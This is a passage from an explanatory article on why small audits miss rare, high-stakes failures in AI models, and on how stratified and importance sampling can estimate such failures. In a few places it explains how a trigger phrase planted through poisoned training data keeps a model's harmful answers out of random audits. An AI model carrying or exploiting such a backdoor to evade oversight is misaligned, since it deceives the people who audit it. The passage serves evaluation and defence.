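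Every alarm therefore needs a second check. In veterinary surveillance, investigators follow up every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out, so analysts usually assume that a program to show that cattle are free of a disease raises no false alarms (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). For an AI developer, 150 second checks at 20 minutes each would take 50 hours, adding little to the 1,500 hours of original grading.

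The second check cannot recover failures that the first graders missed, and it may wrongly dismiss some that they caught. If the first graders catch 70% of failures and the second check confirms 90% of those, the two steps together catch 63% of failures, and the bound for 300 answers with no confirmed failures rises to 1.6%.

### Faults that leave no trace

Meletis and colleagues point out that surveillance data from a disease-free country contain only true negatives and false positives. Analysts can learn nothing about the disease from such data, except perhaps how often the tests raise false alarms. A clean audit is just as limited. False alarms show up in its results, and a second check can deal with them, but correlated answers, missing kinds of question and overlooked failures all produce the same acceptable grades.

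Auditors have to design the audit to prevent these faults or look for them with other evidence. They can choose 300 separate questions before grading begins, and they can compare the audit's mix of topics with traffic records. They can also plant failures to measure how often grading catches errors, but only for errors that someone has already thought of. Random sampling from real use offers some protection against unanticipated kinds of question, but none against unanticipated kinds of failure.

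These faults also compound. Suppose the 300 answers come from 30 questions, and the model fails each question in all ten wordings or in none. Suppose also that graders catch 70% of failures, that when they miss an error in one wording they miss it in the other nine, and that some kinds of question are twice as common in deployment as in the audit. The 95% bound is then about 27%. Without these faults, the same audit results would justify a bound of 1%.

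## Why damage confined to rare, high-stakes inputs goes unseen

Even an audit with independent answers, the right mix of questions and perfect graders can miss serious damage that affects only a few kinds of question.

### The failure rate as a sum over slices

Divide all queries into slices that don't overlap. Write w for a slice's share of queries and r for the failure rate within it. Grouping the queries in the sum Σ D(x) · q(x) by slice gives

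p = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + … + w_K · r_K.

A slice with a small w adds little to p, however large its r. In the running example, drug-dose questions have w = 1/1,000 and, after the damaging round, r = 1/10. A random sample of 300 answers contains 0.3 dose answers on average, and 74% of the time (0.999^300) it contains none. Any dose answer it does contain is 90% likely to be fine, so the overall chance of catching a failure is 3%.

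Tracking overall accuracy doesn't help detect the damage, which lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and by less if some of the affected answers were already bad. If the assistant gets about 98% of answers right, an audit of 300 answers has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, 80 times the largest possible drop. Measuring accuracy to within 0.01 points would take about 7.5 million graded answers.

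The failure rate also gives every failure equal weight. Average harm per answer accounts for severity by summing w · r · c across slices instead of w · r, where c is the harm per failure in each slice. Suppose 2% of answers have an ordinary fault that causes one unit of harm, and a wrong dose causes 1,000. Before the damage, average harm is 0.02. If the damage adds wrong doses in 0.01% of answers, average harm rises to 0.02 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.12, six times as high, while the failure rate rises only from 2.00% to 2.01%. If the same round of training also fixed a tenth of the ordinary faults, the failure rate would fall to 1.81%, but average harm would still be almost six times its original level.

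The cost ratio and the assumption that all the damage falls on one slice of questions are both invented. A small audit would be a fair test if retraining damaged every kind of question equally, but the damage is often uneven, and there is a statistical reason to expect this in a self-training loop.

### What self-training loses first

Models trained on generated data tend to lose rare material before common material. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named the wider process "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A model first loses information about the improbable events in the tails of the original distribution. Later, its output narrows until it barely resembles the original data.

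Their simplest case is a model that learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly. It trains on M samples, generates M new ones for its successor, and so on. If some kind of item has probability q, the chance that a batch contains none of it is

(1 − q)^M,

which is also the formula for a clean audit. An item with a probability of 1/M is missing from a batch about 37% of the time. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it from generated data alone.

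If a general-purpose assistant were trained on 10,000 questions with the same mix as its users' questions, about ten would concern drug doses. A drug that accounts for 1% of dose questions would be missing from the batch 90% of the time. A real network would not immediately lose what it had learned about the drug, because each round of training builds on earlier ones. But in a round where the drug was missing, training would still change the network's weights without any examples about that drug.

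Sampling settings that favor probable text add to the loss and, as *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes, would do so even if the model were perfect.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia text. They trained each generation on text produced by the one before. Performance declined when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of it each time. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. They also produced text that the first model would never have generated, so new errors appeared while the range of ordinary text narrowed.

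Real data can restore a rare topic only if they contain it. In a batch of 10,000 questions with 10% real data, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of the 1,000 real questions mentions the drug from the example.

Researchers disagree about how severe model collapse is in practice. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that models of simple distributions forget slowly when each round has many samples. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training. However, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports proofs that collapse is inevitable if generated data entirely replace the previous training set each round. It also cites an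 argument that speakers of languages with little training data may feel the effects earlier and more severely.

These positions are compatible because they concern different loops. Much depends on whether developers keep adding real data and on how large each batch is. A batch of 10,000 would include about 1,000 examples of a topic that makes up a tenth of queries, but probably none of a topic that makes up one in 100,000. The reassuring results therefore apply least to the rarest topics.

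A rare topic can keep appearing in generated data while its typical examples become scarcer, so checking that it still appears is not enough. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained small image generators on mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Zhang and colleagues explain that when random noise alters the generated examples between rounds, it pushes some common items over the loose boundary of the rare class and scatters the typical rare ones. The class can therefore grow even as it loses typical examples. The study did not test language models, but a developer who only counted dose questions in each batch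 could miss a similar loss.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Radiology offers clear evidence that a model can perform well on average and still have a dangerous weakness. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

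| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had one. The drain is easy to see, so the model did better on patients whom doctors had already treated than on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening.

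The same team looked at a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. It therefore missed about 12 fractures, about four of them subtle, so the subtle 6% of fractures accounted for roughly a third of the misses.

Both weak subgroups were far more common than one query in 1,000, yet neither was visible in the overall scores. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also cite a rough medical truism that serious diseases are less common than mild ones. Where this holds, the failures that matter most tend to occur in the subgroups that contribute least to the average.

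### Compression

Medical imaging shows that a model's weaknesses can concentrate in a subgroup, and research on compression shows that changing a model can cause this. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, either by "pruning", which sets some weights to zero, or by "quantization", which stores the weights less precisely.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, at each of several levels of pruning. Removing half the weights reduced average accuracy from 76.68% to 75.87%, but the change was uneven across classes. Accuracy on 170 classes shifted significantly relative to the average. Some classes gained, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain. At 90% pruning, average accuracy was 72.60% and 637 classes had shifted significantly.

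The smaller counts in the paper are less convincing. Each class had a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, so about 50 of the 1,000 would even if compression had a uniform effect. The mildest quantization method reduced accuracy by only 0.03 points, and 58 classes looked significant, barely more than the 50 expected by luck.

Hooker and colleagues also identified the images on which pruned and unpruned networks tended to disagree. These images were hard even for an unpruned network, which classified only 40% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. People who reviewed the images judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, against 9% of the others. Some of the apparent damage therefore fell on images that had no clear right answer.

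ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so these results concern unusual pictures more than rare classes. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested rare classes directly, using chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. In their X-ray training set, 44,625 images showed no disease and only 88 showed the rarest one. They pruned two kinds of network by four methods. With all four, it generally took less pruning to cut a rarer class's score by a fifth than a common class's, although individual classes broke the pattern. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network stores common diseases in many overlapping ways and rare ones in only a few, so removing weights is more likely to destroy what it has stored about the rare ones.

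Language models show a similar pattern, at least when they are small and the compression is extreme. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh and Dadwhal (2026) asked 27 compressed models to use each of 429 rare English words and define it in one sentence. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than two billion parameters could often still write the word but no longer define it, and they lost more rare words than common ones. A grader who checked only for fluent prose would have missed this damage. Most models above about three billion parameters held up. For larger models, the concern is more often harm to particular languages. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier findings that quantization does the most harm in languages with little training data or non-Latin scripts.

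These experiments show that a change to a model's weights can barely change its average performance while doing much more harm on particular inputs, often including rare ones. None of the experiments involved a self-training loop.

### Faults in production traffic

Concentrated failures also occur in commercial services, for reasons unrelated to training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. Starting on August 5, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company balanced traffic then made the problem worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

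The bug also affected some users repeatedly and others not at all, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud platform, the bug affected fewer than one request in 250,000.

A random sample of 300 Sonnet 4 requests in early August would have had a 91% chance of including a misrouted one. But misrouted requests did not always produce visibly bad answers, and if one in ten did, the sample would have had a 21% chance of including a visibly bad answer. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. User complaints led to the investigation, but they were hard to interpret because three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms. The company has since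 promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes new complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products, none of which affected customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, singled out a bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. From then on, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the model seem forgetful. A tester who never left a session idle that long would not have triggered the bug.

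OpenAI's rare, high-stakes inputs include messages about suicide. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the 0.15% still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. Yet at the 0.05% rate, a random sample of 300 messages would include none with these signs 86% of the time.

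Improvements in such a small share of messages are as hard to see as damage. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 changes reduced undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If the rate had been 10% before the changes, they would have lowered the failure rate across all messages by about 0.003 percentage points.

### The faults that repairs leave behind

Finding and fixing failures makes the remaining ones rarer on average, which makes the next audit less informative. Adams's IBM data show how strong this effect can be. Littlewood reports that Adams sorted the faults in each product into eight classes by the average time a fault would take to cause a failure. The next table covers four of the classes for the first product. The last two columns follow from Adams's figures if each fault causes failures at a constant average rate and engineers successfully repair it after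 the first failure.

| Average time to a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures at the start | Chance that a fault is still there after 100 years of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% | 98% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% | 14% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42% | virtually 0% |

Together, 1,200 customers accumulate a hundred years of use in a month. Fixing the faults revealed by that much use would eliminate about 90% of the failures across all eight classes, but only about 19% of the faults. Almost all the faults in the rarest class would remain.

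Random audits mostly find failures on common kinds of question, so a developer who retrains a model on those failures is correcting it on common questions. After several rounds, the developer should expect a run of clean audits whether or not the model handles rare questions well.

The extreme case is a failure that occurs exactly when a specific trigger does, so the only uncertainty, as Littlewood says of software faults, is when the trigger will next appear. In the slice formula, r is 1 and w may be almost zero. Suppose an attacker has tampered with a model's training data so that a secret phrase makes it give harmful answers. As long as nobody uses the phrase, the failure rate in ordinary traffic is zero, and a random sample of any size will contain no failures. Once the attacker starts using it, the failure rate depends on how often they use it. The trigger need not be in the prompt.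 One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

### Sampling the slice directly

Auditors can deliberately sample a slice that random sampling rarely reaches. In stratified sampling, they draw a fixed number of answers from each slice, then combine the results, weighting each slice by its true share.

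If the graders in the running example checked 300 answers to drug-dose questions alone, they would find about 30 failures. The chance of finding none would be 0.9^300, or about one in 50 trillion. If they found 30, they could estimate that the failure rate on drug-dose questions was between roughly 7% and 14%. Multiplying that range by drug-dose questions' share of all questions would show that they contribute between 0.7 and 1.4 failures per 10,000 answers to the overall rate. At the same pace, grading these 300 answers would take no longer than an ordinary audit of 300.

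If all 300 dose answers were acceptable, the 95% bound on the slice's failure rate would be 1%. The bound on its contribution to the overall failure rate would be

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

A random sample of ordinary traffic would need almost 300,000 clean answers to support a bound that low.

That figure covers only dose questions, and an overall bound requires evidence from every slice. Suppose auditors take n₁ answers from the first slice, n₂ from the second and so on, and all of them are acceptable. For small failure rates, the chance of this is about e^−(n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …). It is at least 5% as long as n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … is no more than about 3. The overall failure rate is highest, within that limit, if all the failures are in the slice that the auditors sampled most thinly for its size. The 95% bound on the overall rate is therefore about

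3 × the largest value of w/n in any slice.

With 300 clean dose answers and 300 clean answers to everything else, the largest w/n is 0.999/300, and the overall bound is still about 1%. To lower it to one in 10,000, each slice needs 30,000 · w answers, which means 30 dose answers and 29,970 others. A random sample of 30,000 would contain the same mix on average. Stratified sampling therefore doesn't reduce the number of answers a developer needs to certify the overall failure rate, if the developer has no other evidence about the remaining slices.

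Sampling each slice separately helps a great deal when some failures do more harm than others. If a slice makes up a share w of all inputs, each failure in it does harm c, and n of its answers are checked, the bound on average harm is 3 times the largest value of w · c/n across slices. Each slice's sample should therefore be proportional to w · c. With the harm values used earlier, the dose slice has w · c = 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1, and everything else has about 1 as well, so it is best to split 600 answers evenly between the two. If all are clean, the average harm is at most about 0.01 per answer. A random sample of 600 from all inputs would miss the dose slice 55% of the time, so it could be clean even if the model failed on every dose question. The average harm could then be 1 per answer, a hundred times higher.

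A developer may also want to publish a separate bound for each slice. With 20 slices and a 95% bound on each, the chance that all 20 bounds hold could be as low as 36%. To be 95% confident in the whole set, the developer can use 99.75% confidence for each bound, which changes the rule of three to a rule of six. After 300 clean answers per slice, each bound would be 2%, and grading all 6,000 answers would take 300 hours.

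The calculation also requires a random sample from the slice and an accurate figure for the slice's share of all inputs. OpenAI's test of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide did not use a random sample, so multiplying its 9% noncompliance rate by the slice's share would not reliably give the slice's contribution to the overall rate.

Finding enough examples from a rare slice is hard. Collecting 300 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts by random reading would take about 600,000 messages. An automatic filter is much faster, but if it wrongly flagged even 1% of other messages, it would produce about 20 false alarms for every real case. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter filter would miss more of the real cases. Cases the filter misses stay in the "everything else" slice, which the audit samples only lightly. Such material is also harder to grade. Clinicians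 who judged ChatGPT's answers on mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Someone has to name the slice

Drug doses are an easy slice to think of. Chest drains were not, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups.

One method was to have an expert list the subgroups in advance and label the test cases accordingly. This worked for hip fractures, but it can miss failures in subgroups that aren't on the list, and a new treatment or disease can make the list out of date. Another method was to have a radiologist look for patterns in the model's errors, which revealed the problem with chest drains. This method can't be used when an audit finds no errors.

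In the third method, which was automatic, a simple algorithm grouped the X-rays by the model's internal representation of them, and the team compared groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, a strong clue to anyone inspecting the groups that the model did worse on cases without drains. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method did not separate the known subgroups. It also works only if the model makes errors on the X-rays being grouped, since otherwise there is no high-error group.

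Later work has found further obstacles. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have on file, such as a patient's age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that automatic grouping can also miss failures, because training teaches a network to ignore details that seem irrelevant to its task, such as how the image was taken. If one of those details causes the failures, the network's internal representation may not contain enough information to separate the affected images.

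Auditors have to choose which slices of inputs to test because there are too many to test them all. Five attributes with ten values each, such as topic, language, length, the user's age and time since the last message, define 100,000 combinations. Testing 300 answers for each combination would require 30 million answers.

A named slice can also be too broad. Suppose the retrained assistant fails only on questions about one drug, and that drug comes up in one dose question in 1,000. A random sample of 300 dose answers then has a 74% chance of containing no answers about that drug.

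## Estimating rare failures by importance sampling

Oversampling a slice works because auditors know its true share of queries and can correct for the extra draws. Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual queries. Auditors draw queries from a substitute distribution, called the proposal distribution, in which failures are more common. They then weight each failure to correct for the change in how often its query is drawn. With a good proposal, 300 answers can be enough to estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000, but an audit of the same size with a bad proposal usually gives an estimate of zero and no sign that anything is wrong.

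### The weighted estimate

As before, D(x) is the share of real queries that are query x. Write A(x) for that query's share in the proposal. (Most papers call the two distributions P and Q.) A query that is 50 times as common in the proposal as in real use should count a fiftieth as much, so each failure gets the weight D(x)/A(x). Acceptable answers count as zero. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · (the sum of D(x)/A(x) over all failures found).

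This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated audits is the true rate. A single draw picks query x with probability A(x), the answer fails with probability q(x), and the failure then adds D(x)/A(x). The average contribution of one draw is therefore

Σ A(x) · q(x) · D(x)/A(x) = Σ D(x) · q(x) = p.

A(x) cancels out as long as it is above zero for every query on which the model can fail. The estimate leaves out failures on any query that the proposal never draws.

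In the running example, the assistant fails on a tenth of drug-dose questions, which make up one in 1,000 queries. Suppose auditors draw 300 queries and toss a coin each time to decide whether to take a dose question or something else. Dose questions then have a share of 1/1,000 in real use and 1/2 in the proposal, so a failure on one has a weight of 0.002. About 150 of the draws will be dose questions, and about 15 of those will get bad answers. The estimate is

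15 × 0.002 / 300 = 1/10,000.

The importance sampling estimate has a standard error of about 25% of the true rate. A random sample of ordinary traffic would need about 158,000 answers to be as accurate, and grading them would take about 7,900 hours instead of 15.

The weights are accurate only if the shares used to calculate them are accurate. If dose questions actually make up one query in 500, every weight should be twice as large, and the audit underestimates the failure rate by half.

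### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal draws nothing but failures, in their true proportions. For a model that always answers a given query the same way, it is

A(x) = D(x)/p

for every query that fails, and zero for the rest. Each draw is then a failure with weight D(x)/A(x) = p, so a single draw gives the exact failure rate. If the model's answers vary, the ideal proposal draws failing pairs of a query and an answer instead.

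Nobody can build this proposal beforehand, because it requires knowing p and every failure the model can make. Practical methods try to approximate it, and they can fall short by drawing too few failures or by drawing some failures far less often than others of equal importance. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate along these lines. If h is the share of draws that fail, and v is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean, then

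(relative error)² = (1 − h)/(h · n) + v/(h · n).

In the dose example, h is 0.05 and every failure has the same weight, so v is zero. The right-hand side is 0.95/15, and its square root is the 25% given above.

### When the failures are somewhere else

Suppose the round of training damaged answers to questions about mixing household chemicals instead of the dose answers. If these questions make up one query in 1,000 and a tenth of the answers to them are now wrong, the failure rate is still one in 10,000. But half the auditors' draws still go to drug doses, and only about one draw in 2,000 concerns chemicals.

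This audit has a 98.5% chance of finding no failures, in which case the estimate and its standard error are both zero, as in any audit that finds none. In the other 1.5% of cases, the audit almost always finds one failure, with a weight of about 2, and the estimate is 0.67%, which is 67 times the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased because the zeros and the overestimates average out to the true rate of one in 10,000.

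A less obvious problem arises when only some of the failures are in the expected place. The next table keeps the failure rate at one in 10,000 and the half-and-half proposal, and changes only where the failures are.

| Share of failures on dose questions | Usual estimate, per 10,000 | Apparent error | True relative error | Random answers that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 25% | 25% | 158,000 |
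| Nine-tenths | 0.9 | 27% | 259% | 1,500 |
| None | 0 | 0% | 816% | 150 |

In the middle row, the usual estimate is only slightly low. The true error is large because about one audit in 700 finds a failure elsewhere, which has a thousand times the weight of a dose failure. Auditors who ran the audit once would typically see about a dozen failures, almost certainly all with the same weight, and conclude that the method had worked very well.

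The effective sample size, a common check on the weights, also does not reveal failures that the audit missed. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares, and it falls when a few weights dominate. For 14 equal weights it is 14, the best possible value, even if the audit missed failures.

### Mixing in ordinary queries

Large weights are the main danger, and auditors can limit them by drawing part of the sample from ordinary traffic, which statisticians call defensive sampling. If a fraction m of the draws comes from ordinary traffic, A(x) is at least m · D(x) for every query, so no weight can exceed 1/m. This cap is 2 when half the draws come from ordinary traffic and 10 when a tenth do.

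Mixing also gives every query that occurs in real use a nonzero chance of being drawn, which the proof of unbiasedness requires, but it doesn't make distant failures easy to find. The coin-toss proposal draws half its queries from outside the slice, and its weights never exceed 2, yet it misses the failures on chemical questions 98.5% of the time.

Capping the weights lets us calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that is valid for any sample size. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bound for control systems, for example a car that must brake in time from any of a range of starting positions. The method first trains a statistical model to find the dangerous starting conditions, then draws extra samples from those conditions.

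In the braking simulation, where the failure rate was about 0.8%, the bound approached the true rate faster than the ordinary exact bound did. In the second test, a simulated quadrotor drone, the learned region missed some of the failures. A million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from direct sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%. Both systems failed roughly a hundred times as often as the assistant in the running example.

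### Why a clean audit proves no more than before

An importance-sampled audit that finds no failures gives an estimated failure rate of zero. Without outside knowledge of where the failures are, it does not justify an upper bound below 3/n, even if the auditors focused on the inputs that seemed most dangerous.

To see why, divide all real queries into 10,000 groups, each with one ten-thousandth of the traffic. The proposal may favor some groups and neglect others, but its shares of the groups have to add up to 1. At least one group therefore gets no more than one ten-thousandth of the draws. Now suppose that the model fails on every query in that group and on no others. Its failure rate is exactly one in 10,000, and the chance of a clean audit is at least

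(1 − 1/10,000)^n.

This is the same chance as for a random sample of ordinary traffic, so certifying a failure rate below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence still takes at least 29,956 clean draws. If some queries are too common to allow equal groups, the argument still works by letting the model fail on a query only part of the time. The same reasoning applies to any target rate, so every proposal has some possible pattern of failures that it is no better at finding than random sampling.

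Choosing each query in light of earlier answers does not help either if failures are scattered at random among all possible queries, because the auditors have nothing to learn from until the first failure appears. If one in 10,000 possible queries fails, any 300 different queries the auditors pick, even one at a time, have about a 97% chance of including no failures.

A clean audit with a skewed proposal gives a worse bound than a clean random sample. The factor W, which corrects the bound when an audit's mix of questions differs from real use, is the largest value of D(x)/A(x). W can't be below 1, because the shares D and A each add up to 1. For the coin-toss proposal W is about 2, so 300 clean answers give a bound of about 2% instead of 1%. The formula from Dietrich and colleagues, which must hold for any set of weighted results, gives 5.8% at 95% confidence.

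Finding failures where they were expected does not solve this problem. The audit that found 15 failures on dose questions also included about 150 clean answers on other subjects, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2% on those subjects. The audit measured the dose failures well, but it can't certify that the model's overall failure rate is close to one in 10,000.

Auditors need evidence from outside the audit to set a lower bound on the share of failures that concern drug doses. If they could justify a lower bound of nine-tenths, 150 clean dose answers would limit the overall failure rate to about one in 45,000. That result depends almost entirely on the lower bound, for which the audit provides hardly any evidence.

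In a self-training loop, a proposal distribution based on failures from earlier rounds goes out of date. It concentrates on the questions that the old model got wrong. If the developer has since trained the model on those questions, the new model's failures are likely to be elsewhere.

### Learning where a model fails

Importance sampling is still very useful for measuring failures when auditors can find some failures to start from. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (five nines is 99.999% accuracy), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested it on nine school arithmetic word problems. They turned the names and numbers into variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. A program could check the answers, and the weights were easy to calculate because every version was equally likely in the original distribution.

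The experiments used three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning effort set low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each problem several times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer. In the leading examples, most of a model's failures on a template shared the same value of one variable.

| Model | Value that most failures shared | Share of failures |
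|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | A "1" for water in a ratio of sugar to water | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 as the fraction of blue balls | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 in an area calculation | 81% |

The Qwen model tended to read the "1" as one cup and convert it to teaspoons, which the problem did not require. Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim and colleagues found these values with the cross-entropy method, which improves a proposal in rounds. The first round draws each variable's values equally often. The method then keeps the problems that the model got wrong, weights them by D(x)/A(x), and calculates how often each value occurs among them. The next proposal moves a tenth of the way toward those frequencies. These updates aim to reduce the cross-entropy, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the proposal and the ideal one. After ten rounds,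 values that cause failures are much more common, and the auditors mix in some of the original distribution before making their estimate.

The method has two weaknesses. It adjusts each variable separately, so it is less suited to failures that need a particular combination of values. It also updates its proposal using only the failures it finds, so if a round produces none, the next round uses the same proposal.

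The largest gain was for Gemini on the area template, where direct sampling needed 156 times as many runs as importance sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. The next largest gain was 17-fold, many were between twofold and tenfold, and a few settings showed no gain or a slight loss. The gains were small where failures were common and spread out, as on a template that Gemini got wrong 2.6% of the time.

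The gain also depended heavily on the number of votes per problem. Gemini's gain was 156 with a majority vote over 16 answers, but only 1.06 on the same template with four. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong, which a proposal distribution over questions can target. An assistant that gives each user a single answer has both kinds of failure, and Kim and colleagues warn that their method may work less well there. They also count all the votes on one problem as one run, even when the model generates 16 answers.

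To check the estimates, they stored 16 to 40 answers for each problem and made a billion random draws from this pool, which gave them a very precise failure rate. They then repeated each estimate 100 times and counted how often its 99% interval contained that rate. They reported only settings in which 98% to 100% of the intervals contained the rate, and based the reported gains on the best of these. The results show the method can work well, but an auditor who didn't already know the failure rate could not pick the settings this way.

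For some templates and models, the paper found no failures and reported an upper limit of 0.00053%, or about one in 190,000. This is the ordinary zero-failure limit for a million runs at 99.5% one-sided confidence, so the learned proposals did not improve it.

### Rarer outputs from smaller models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) covers much rarer events in a more artificial setting. Wu and Hilton gave tiny language models with one, two or four layers random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from eight distributions. The models always chose their most likely next token. The rare event was that a model chose one particular token, and the probability of this on a random input was between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

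Wu and Hilton compared four methods, two of which used importance sampling. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to produce most of the events even once. One importance sampling method estimated how much each input token raised the target's score and drew tokens with larger estimated effects more often, treating every position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs that gave the target a high score. The remaining two fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated into its tail.

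Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average. The method that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random-walk method worked better on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

The reference values for the true probabilities came from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, which is ample for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. But an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in that sample, so the reference values for the rarest events could be off by half.

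The bigger problem was that many estimates were zero. The scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty, so before scoring they adjusted each method's results with a fitted curve that moved the zeros to positive values. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that fitting this curve requires the true probabilities of other rare events, which an auditor would not have. They add that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest targets. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The ranking of the methods they tested depended on that choice.

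For some events, no search will work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their research, gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. Yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Auditors face a similar search problem when an attacker has planted a secret phrase in a model, but they have no equally easy way to estimate the probability.

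### Sampling the answers instead of the questions

A model may also very occasionally give a harmful answer to a question it normally handles well. To estimate how likely this is, auditors can keep the question fixed and change the distribution of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 requests for harmful help and five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, an automatic judge found its answer harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

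One proposal is to use an altered version of the same model that gives harmful answers more often. Auditors sample answers from the altered version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They can calculate this ratio exactly because language models assign a probability to every word they write, whereas they usually have to guess how often real users ask a given question.

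Long answers make the weights unstable, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its words. If each of 100 words is 5% more likely under the original model than under the altered one, the weight is about 130. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the original model's probabilities into the altered version's at each word, and by letting the original model finish answers that the altered one has begun. Mixing at each word protects less than mixing whole queries, because a half-and-half mixture caps the ratio for each word at 2, which allows a ratio of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for ten words.

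With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues say that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

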